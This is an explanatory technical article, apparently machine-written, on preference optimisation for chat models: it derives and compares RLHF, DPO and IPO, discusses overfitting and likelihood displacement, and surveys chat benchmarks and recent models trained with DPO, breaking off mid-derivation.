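# IPO and related preference optimisation methods for chat models

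## Training a chat model on pairs of ranked answers

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the better answer. Developers apply these methods to chat models after the models have learned to predict text and imitate example answers. Until 2023, the standard way to use such comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers trained a second model to score answers, then trained the chat model by trial and error to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaced those two stages with a single loss function on the pairs. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) changed that loss so that the chat model would fit the labels less closely, and many other variants have appeared since.

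### Preference pairs and the people or models who label them

Nathan Lambert gives a simple example in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than long ones. The other mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff" and adds that it's basically just physics. An annotator picks the first, so it becomes the chosen answer and the other becomes the rejected answer. The prompt, the two answers and the label make up a preference pair. Papers usually write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected answer (the loser).

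"Chosen" means only "better than the other answer". Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers in a pair can be wrong, or both right.

The annotators may be paid workers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank answers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). They ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so roughly a quarter of the labels could have been reversed if a different contractor had done the ranking. This matters for any method that treats a label as certain.

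Comparisons also come from users. Chat applications sometimes show two answers and record which one the user picks. In mathematics, a program can label the answers by pairing a correct one with an incorrect one. A language model can also replace the human annotator, which is called AI feedback. This is popular partly because human comparisons are expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for them as small, and many teams new to RLHF skip human data altogether. Annotators often grade how much better one answer is on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the grade to a win or loss before training.

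### The policy, the reference model and the KL divergence

The literature borrows the word "policy" from reinforcement learning for the language model under training. The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Since a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

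The product of an answer's token probabilities is tiny, so everyone works with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A 50-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.4 has a log-probability of $50\times\ln 0.4$, or about −46.

Before preference training, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but developers normally compute it only on the answer tokens. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. SFT teaches the model what an answer looks like, but it cannot use the information that one answer is worse than another.

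A frozen copy of the SFT model then serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Preference training starts the policy from the same weights and updates only the policy. When no SFT model exists, developers have to make a substitute. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had no SFT model for a dialogue dataset, so they made a reference by fine-tuning a pretrained model on the chosen answers alone.

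The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference gives each 50%, and the policy gives them 80% and 20%. The divergence is then $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.5)\approx 0.19$. It averages the log of the ratio between policy and reference probabilities over answers drawn from the policy, so an answer that the policy has stopped producing contributes almost nothing.

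### From pairs to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

To turn comparisons into something a model can maximise, RLHF assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the scores determine how often one answer beats another. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the assumption precise:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

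where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. No finite gap gives 100%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing.

(The 73% here has nothing to do with the 73% agreement between OpenAI's contractors. If two people each pick the same answer independently with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so 73% agreement corresponds to $p\approx 0.84$ and a score gap of about 1.6, pretending for simplicity that every pair has the same gap.)

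A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. Developers typically take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They train it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the logistic loss over the pairs:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. At a tie it is 0.69, and with the chosen answer 1 point behind it is 1.31. The loss keeps falling as the chosen answer's lead grows, but it never reaches zero.

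Reward models often mispredict individual labels. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the labels from four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted about 72% of preferences from the contractors they had trained on and about 70% from the group left out. The contractors agreed with each other at a similar rate, so much of the remaining error probably reflects disagreement between people.

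### Expected reward minus a penalty for drifting

Given a reward model, the obvious next step is to train the policy to produce answers with high scores. Doing only that goes wrong. The scores are reliable only for answers resembling those in the reward model's training data, and a policy with no other constraint can drift towards strange text that happens to score well, or collapse onto a single answer. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference:

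$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Most of the methods related to DPO start from the fact that this problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Write the KL term out as an expectation, then divide everything by $-\beta$, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log u(x,y)\big],\qquad u(x,y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

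This looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and $u$, except that $u$ does not sum to 1 over all answers. Call its sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it. The objective becomes the KL divergence between $\pi$ and a proper distribution $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

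The optimal policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more a given difference in reward favours the better answer. If two answers each have a probability of 50% under the reference model, and their rewards are 1 and 0, the better answer's probability rises to 73% with $\beta=1$, 88% with $\beta=0.5$ and 99.995% with $\beta=0.1$.

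We can't compute the policy directly from the formula, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible to calculate for a real language model. RLHF instead draws answers from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the weights step by step, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

### The implicit reward and the margin

DPO and its relatives get around $Z(x)$ by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

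$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences between rewards. The remaining term, $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, is meaningful for any policy, optimal or not, and is the policy's implicit reward for the answer. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference, and negative if less probable.

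For a preference pair, the useful quantity is the difference between the two log-ratios. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that introduced IPO, write it as $h$:

$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

This is the margin. Computing it takes four log-probabilities, two from each model. With invented but realistic numbers:

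| Answer | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42.0 | −43.0 | +1.0 |
| Rejected | −45.5 | −44.5 | −1.0 |

The margin is $1.0-(-1.0)=2.0$. Relative to the reference, the policy has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by $e^2$, about 7.4. With $\beta=0.1$, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the implicit rewards differ by $\beta h=0.2$, and the Bradley–Terry model converts that gap into a 55% chance that the chosen answer wins. (DPO's loss is the reward model's logistic loss with $\beta h$ in place of the score gap.)

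At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so $h$ is zero for every pair. $h$ is also purely relative. If the policy's log-probabilities had been −44.0 and −47.5, both answers would have become less probable than under the reference, but $h$ would still be 2.0.

Azar and colleagues use $\tau$ for the strength of the KL penalty, and Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta$. Both symbols have the same role in the objective, but the same value has different effects in the two losses.

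### Offline and online training

In offline training, the pairs are fixed before training begins, so the policy doesn't need to generate answers. The training program only computes the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the answers already in the dataset. In *Lecture 6* of the same course, Lambert calls methods that train on static pairs direct alignment algorithms.

Online training draws new answers from the policy as it learns, so it needs a judge, such as a reward model or another language model, to evaluate them during training. In *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) further divide online methods into on-policy training, where the model being updated produces the answers, and off-policy training, where another model does. Practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely for preference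 pairs whose answers come from the same family of models.

Offline training is cheaper and simpler, but its answers may come from a model that writes somewhat differently from the policy, and the mismatch can grow as training changes the policy. For their summarisation experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used human comparisons of summaries from a different, though similarly trained, SFT model. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), a Google DeepMind team found a clear advantage for online methods and could not explain it by the quality or coverage of the offline data alone. As a compromise, developers can collect a batch of pairs, train on it, and collect the next batch from the improved model.

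### How the chat benchmarks score a model

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so the three benchmarks that recur in this literature all use a language model as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this is reasonable. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. But when GPT-4 was shown two very similar answers in both orders, it reached a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. Otherwise, it usually favoured whichever answer came first.

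MT-Bench, from the same paper, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 grades each reply out of 10, and the score is the average over the 160 replies.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with one from a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the model's answer. Long answers inflate this number. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. They correct for length with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate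 of how the model would fare if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With the same prompts, the length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) have the judge compare each answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, once in each order. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts to obtain a win rate. They counted a benchmark as separating two models if the models' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Among 20 leading models of the time, Arena-Hard separated 87% of pairs, length-controlled AlpacaEval 83%, and MT-Bench 23%. A small MT-Bench difference between two versions of the same chat model is therefore weak evidence that one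 training method beats another.

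## Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and how it overfits

DPO trains the chat model directly with the reward model's logistic loss. Training without a separate reward model is simpler, but it removes a safeguard that RLHF had more or less by accident.

### Deriving the loss

Inverting the formula for the optimal policy gives the reward as $\beta\log\rho(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$, where $\rho(y)$ stands for the ratio $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Exponentiating this gives $e^{r(x,y)}=Z(x)^\beta\rho(y)^\beta$, which goes straight into the Bradley–Terry model:

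$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{Z(x)^\beta\rho(y_w)^\beta}{Z(x)^\beta\rho(y_w)^\beta+Z(x)^\beta\rho(y_l)^\beta}=\frac{1}{1+\big(\rho(y_l)/\rho(y_w)\big)^\beta}=\sigma(\beta h)$$

Every term contains the factor $Z(x)^\beta$, so it cancels. The last step uses the fact that $\log\big(\rho(y_w)/\rho(y_l)\big)$ is the margin $h$. Now replace the unknown optimal policy with the policy under training, and choose its weights $\theta$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible:

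$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h)\big]$$

A pair with a margin of 2.0 has a loss of 0.60 at $\beta=0.1$, compared with 0.69 before training. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half.

The substitution doesn't restrict which preferences the method can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written in the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ after adding a constant that depends only on the prompt.

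### A push that shrinks but never stops

Differentiating the loss on one pair gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracket is the direction that raises the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, sets the strength of the push on the margin. With $\beta=0.1$:

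| Margin $h$ | Fitted chance that the chosen answer wins | Loss | Push on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.00067 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.0000045 |

Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, relative to the reference, get the largest weight in the gradient. When Rafailov and colleagues weighted all pairs equally instead, the language model could degenerate. But the sigmoid weight is positive for every finite margin, so every pair keeps pushing its own margin upwards, and only a contrary label can counteract this.

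### When one answer always wins

Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and the dataset contains many labels for this pair. The labels favouring A push the margin $h$ up with strength $0.8\,\beta\sigma(-\beta h)$, and those favouring B push it down with strength $0.2\,\beta\sigma(\beta h)$. The two balance where $\sigma(\beta h)=0.8$, or $\beta h=\ln 4\approx 1.39$. In this case $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. At $\beta=1$ the policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by 4, and at $\beta=0.1$ by $4^{10}$, about a million.

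Azar and colleagues point out that if A beats B in every comparison, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the preferences only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy then gives B zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$. Increasing $\beta$ has no effect because an infinite gap divided by a larger $\beta$ is still infinite. The closer the preferences come to certainty, the less the KL penalty constrains the policy.

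Real preferences are rarely certain, but small samples can make them look certain. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, three independent labels will all favour A 51% of the time, and a single label will always make the preference look certain. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, or a few at most. In this example, a single label favours B one time in five, and DPO then pushes the better answer's probability towards zero.

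In principle, RLHF has the same problem, because the reward model's logistic loss is also smallest when the gap between the two answers' scores is infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that reward models underfit in practice because regularisation keeps their scores finite, which gives the policy finite targets too. For example, if the reference model considers two answers equally likely and $\beta=1$, a reward model that stops at a gap of 3 leaves the losing answer with a probability of 4.7%, while the exact DPO solution leaves it with none. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model, and IPO addresses the problem by giving the margin a finite target.

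This argument assumes the policy can fit each pair separately. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so the labels on similar pairs partly limit how closely it can fit any one of them. The size of this effect has to be measured, and Azar and colleagues tested their theory on small problems with a handful of possible answers rather than on a language model.

### Perfect scores without the chosen answers

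*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can drive the probability of the chosen answer towards zero, along with that of the rejected answer. The paper assumes that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for every answer. Under these assumptions, Proposition 1 states that every global minimiser of the DPO loss has an infinite margin on every pair, for any positive $\beta$. Corollary 1 states that, at these minimisers, the rejected answers' total probability goes to zero, while each chosen answer's probability only has to stay above zero.

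Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, where A is chosen, B is rejected, and C appears nowhere in the data. The reference model gives A and B equal probability. One policy puts nearly all its probability on A and $10^{-54}$ on B. Another gives A a probability of $10^{-6}$, B $10^{-60}$, and C everything else. Both policies have a margin of 124 and a DPO loss of 0.000004 at $\beta=0.1$, even though the second almost always produces C, which could be nonsense, instead of the answer that annotators liked.

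Fisch and colleagues consider their assumptions more realistic than they first appear, since models have far more parameters than datasets have pairs. Rankings of several answers break the no-overlap assumption, although a flexible policy can still fit a consistent ranking with ever larger gaps. The corollary does not prove that training reaches the bad minimisers, so Fisch and colleagues also work through a case in which it does.

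The example is a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and context. Each token has one fixed probability, and an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has five words, all equally likely at first, and DPO trains on one pair: "the film was good" over "the film was bad". The three shared words cancel out of the margin between the answers, so training raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount. This adds more probability to "good" than it removes from "bad". Since the five probabilities must sum to 1, the difference comes from "the", "film" and "was", which the chosen answer also contains.

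| Margin $h$ | "the film was good" | "the film was bad" | "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.00027 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.00060 | 0.000011 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.000070 | 0.00000017 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.00000028 | 0.000000000013 | 0.92 |

The chosen answer's probability rises a little, then collapses. At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 10 still leaves a loss of 0.31 and more than half of the initial gradient weight, so the collapse comes long before the loss gets near zero. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that gradient descent steadily lowers an upper bound on the chosen answer's probability and moves probability towards strings made only of the most distinguishing token. The chosen answer's probability falls faster when the two answers are similar.

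*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the KL penalty. If $t$ is the ratio of an answer's policy probability to its reference probability, the answer contributes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,t\log t$ to the divergence. This contribution is lowest, and negative, at $t=1/e$, or about 37% of the reference probability. The contributions of all possible answers can't sum to less than zero, because lowering one answer's probability means raising another's. But Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different optimisation problem, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those in it, every solution to that optimisation problem cuts both the chosen and the rejected answer to 37% of their reference probability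 or less.

### Falling probabilities in trained models

Language models use context, so DPO doesn't normally teach them to repeat "good" forever. The fall in the chosen answer's probability, which researchers call likelihood displacement, does carry over. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a simple record from GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, trained on 100 dialogue pairs:

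| Epoch | Average log-probability, chosen | Average log-probability, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 |

The gap between the answers grew from 11.7 to 128.6 while both became less probable. A thousand passes over 100 pairs is extreme, but displacement doesn't require that much training or long answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then trained each model on a single prompt at a time, with answers one token long. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They found similar falls with IPO.

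Razin and colleagues explain this by how a model scores tokens. The final layer compares an internal vector for the context with a vector for each token. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If those two token vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder may point towards a third token with an unrelated or opposite meaning. For longer answers, they measure similarity using the model's internal vectors for the two answers.

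When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Many pairs contained two refusals, and training moved probability from the preferred refusal to compliance. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term that rewards imitation of the chosen answer. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports little decline in the probability of chosen answers with such a term, but includes no comparison run without it. Mathematics is also vulnerable because few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which DPO tended to weaken mathematical reasoning.

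However, a fall in the chosen answers' probability is not always a failure. If developers fine-tuned the reference on the chosen answers, those answers resemble samples from the reference. Their average log-ratio is then roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which has to become negative as soon as the policy changes. The probability may also move to equally good answers with different wording. In other cases, the probability falls from a peak but stays above its starting value. In one vision-language model in *ACPO* (2026), the chosen answers' implicit reward rose and then declined to about +2, so they were still more probable than under the reference, while the rejected answers' reward dropped to about −25.

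### Early stopping

The bag-of-words table suggests stopping training while the chosen answer is still gaining probability. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with weak regularisation, most win rates peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then fell as the KL divergence kept growing. Win rates also rose at first as the chosen answers lost probability, and fell only after that loss passed a threshold.

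Choosing when to stop is harder, because in the same experiments neither DPO's loss nor its accuracy at ranking the pairs had much relation to the win rate. Developers therefore have to generate answers from several checkpoints and judge them. Fisch and colleagues note that similar pairs degenerate quickly while distinct pairs may still be underfitted, so a single stopping point early enough to protect the similar pairs sacrifices learning on the distinct ones. Early stopping also leaves unchanged the solution that the loss pushes the policy towards. They instead train the policy to match the finite reward gaps of an explicit reward model.

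### What β controls

Lambert's lecture gives the usual account that a large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference and a small one lets it move further. This is true of the exact solution when the fitted reward gaps are finite. Fisch and colleagues conclude that, with one-sided labels, $\beta$ can limit how fast training approaches the degenerate solution but can't change which solution it approaches.

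$\beta$ also affects training speed in two opposing ways. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, observes that $\beta$ appears twice in the push $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. A larger $\beta$ makes every step bigger through the factor in front, but it also makes the push fade at a smaller margin through the sigmoid. At the start of training the push is exactly $\beta/2$, so dividing $\beta$ by ten also divides the initial gradient by ten.

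Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. The final KL divergence was 0.83 per token at $\beta=0.002$ and only 0.54 at $\beta=0.01$, as the usual account predicts. But at still smaller values the policy barely moved. A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose training effectively stops once the push falls below some tolerance $\epsilon$, which depends on the learning rate, noise and length of the run. Solving $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)=\epsilon$ gives the final margin:

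$$h=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\epsilon}-1\right)\quad\text{for }\beta>2\epsilon$$

When $\beta$ is below $2\epsilon$, the policy does not move from its starting point. The margin peaks near $\beta=4.6\,\epsilon$ and declines after that. For Kruzhilov's runs, the fitted tolerance $\epsilon$ was about 0.0006, which puts the peak near $\beta=0.003$. The formula also fits the overfitting argument, because the final margin grows without limit for every $\beta$ as the tolerance shrinks.

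Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each update, hide much of this effect at ordinary values of $\beta$, and retuning the learning rate can compensate for some of the rest. Separately, the loss depends only on the product $\beta h$, so a margin of 10 at $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 100 at $\beta=0.01$ produce the same loss. Loss curves from runs with different $\beta$ therefore don't show which policy has moved further.

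### When DPO and reward-based training agree

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy if RLHF's reward model exactly minimises its logistic loss and DPO's $\beta$ equals RLHF's KL weight. This holds even if the labels come from people with different preferences.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the agreement needs a further condition: the RLHF-optimal policy must give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. For a true reward gap $\Delta r$, this requires

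$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference makes the rejected answer 1,000 times as probable as the chosen one, and people prefer the chosen answer 80% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy multiplies the chosen answer's odds by about a million, which reverses the order. At $\beta=0.5$ it multiplies them by only 16, so the rejected answer is still about 62 times as probable. According to Yang and colleagues' theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the condition holds for every pair.

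That conclusion is too strong. $Z(x)$ cancels regardless of which answer the optimal policy ranks first. In the example, both methods have the same optimum, which ranks the rejected answer first. The condition determines whether that optimum ranks the chosen answer first.

Yang and colleagues make a stronger case about training. DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference, so the loss can fall while the policy still ranks the rejected answer first. If the reference's log-probability for the chosen answer is 50 lower than for the rejected one, which can easily happen when the chosen answer is longer, the order reverses only at a margin of 50. At $\beta=0.1$, the gradient weight has by then shrunk to about one seventy-fifth of its initial value. They propose adding a constraint that favours ranking the chosen answer first. The larger practical difference between DPO and RLHF is still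 the one Azar and colleagues identified. RLHF usually uses an underfitted reward model, which keeps it from driving reward gaps towards infinity as its logistic loss would allow.

### DPO in recent models

Developers still use DPO, though usually as one stage among several. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using it to train a fully open reasoning model. Further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse, so the developers paired this kind of reasoning with much weaker answers and trained on the pairs with DPO. This approach, called delta learning, assumes that the quality gap within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer.

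AMD used the same preference data for Instella-MoE, a model that routes each token through a few of its many expert subnetworks. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe a run on 150,000 pairs, with $\beta=5.0$, a very low learning rate and only three quarters of a pass through the data. Their first attempt scored below the SFT model because the mechanism that balances work between experts, rather than the DPO loss itself, changed the leading expert for 54% of tokens. Switching off this mechanism reduced that to 5%, and DPO then improved answer quality while preserving reasoning.

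Mistral uses an online version of DPO to train both the instruction-following and reasoning variants of Ministral 3. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the policy writes two answers to each prompt, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is better. The loss uses these probabilities instead of treating one answer as the certain winner. The team also rescales the loss to make it less sensitive to $\beta$, and automatically marks answers stuck in endless repetition as losers. It found that this method matched human preferences clearly better than offline DPO. *Thomson* (2026) reports that its model goes through two DPO stages before reinforcement learning, because SFT made the model forget more of its general abilities than DPO did.

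Lambert's lecture also lists SmolLM 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 as models trained with DPO, the last two with modified versions. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineering resources to use methods with higher peak performance.

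## Identity preference optimisation (IPO)

DPO translates preferences into reward gaps, and a preference of 100% translates into an infinite gap. IPO works with the win probabilities themselves. These can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty still has force when every label favours the same answer. The resulting loss is the squared difference between each pair's margin and a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$. (*IPO* (2025) introduces an unrelated method with the same abbreviation.)

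### The general objective, ΨPO

Azar and colleagues derive IPO from a family of objectives that they call ΨPO, after the Greek letter psi. Let $\mu$ be the model that wrote the answers in the preference data, and let $p^*(y\succ y')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\ y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

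The policy being trained generates one answer, and a second policy, $\mu$, generates another. The reward is $\Psi(p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first answer is preferred to the second and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function.

One choice is the log-odds, $\Psi(q)=\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, then $q=\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, and taking the log-odds undoes the sigmoid:

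$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y\succ y')\big)\big]=r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[r(y')\big]$$

The last term is the same for every answer the policy could generate, so dropping it leaves the RLHF objective with $\tau$ in place of $\beta$. DPO has the same optimum, so under Bradley–Terry it is ΨPO with the log-odds function as Ψ.

The log-odds put a strange value on near-certain wins. Raising an answer's win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, which is as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Going from 99.9% to 100% adds infinity. Azar and colleagues conclude that $\Psi$ should be bounded, and the simplest bounded choice is the identity function, $\Psi(q)=q$, which gives IPO its name:

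$$\max_\pi\ p^*(\pi\succ\mu)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p^*(\pi\succ\mu)$ is the average probability that the policy's answer beats one from $\mu$. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as the ordinary RLHF objective with the reward replaced by an answer's expected win probability against the reference model, which is the case $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective doesn't assume that answers have hidden scores, so it allows people to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

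The bound on the reward also limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference model. The optimal policy must score at least as high on the objective as the reference model, so its KL penalty can't exceed its gain in win probability. That gain is at most 1, so the KL divergence is at most $1/\tau$ whatever the preferences are.

### From the objective to a loss on labelled pairs

The exact solution has the same form as in RLHF, with the win probability in place of the reward:

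$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p^*(y\succ\mu)/\tau}$$

where $p^*(y\succ\mu)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats an answer from $\mu$. Taking logarithms for two answers and subtracting removes $Z$:

$$h_{\pi^*}(y,y')=\frac{p^*(y\succ\mu)-p^*(y'\succ\mu)}{\tau}$$

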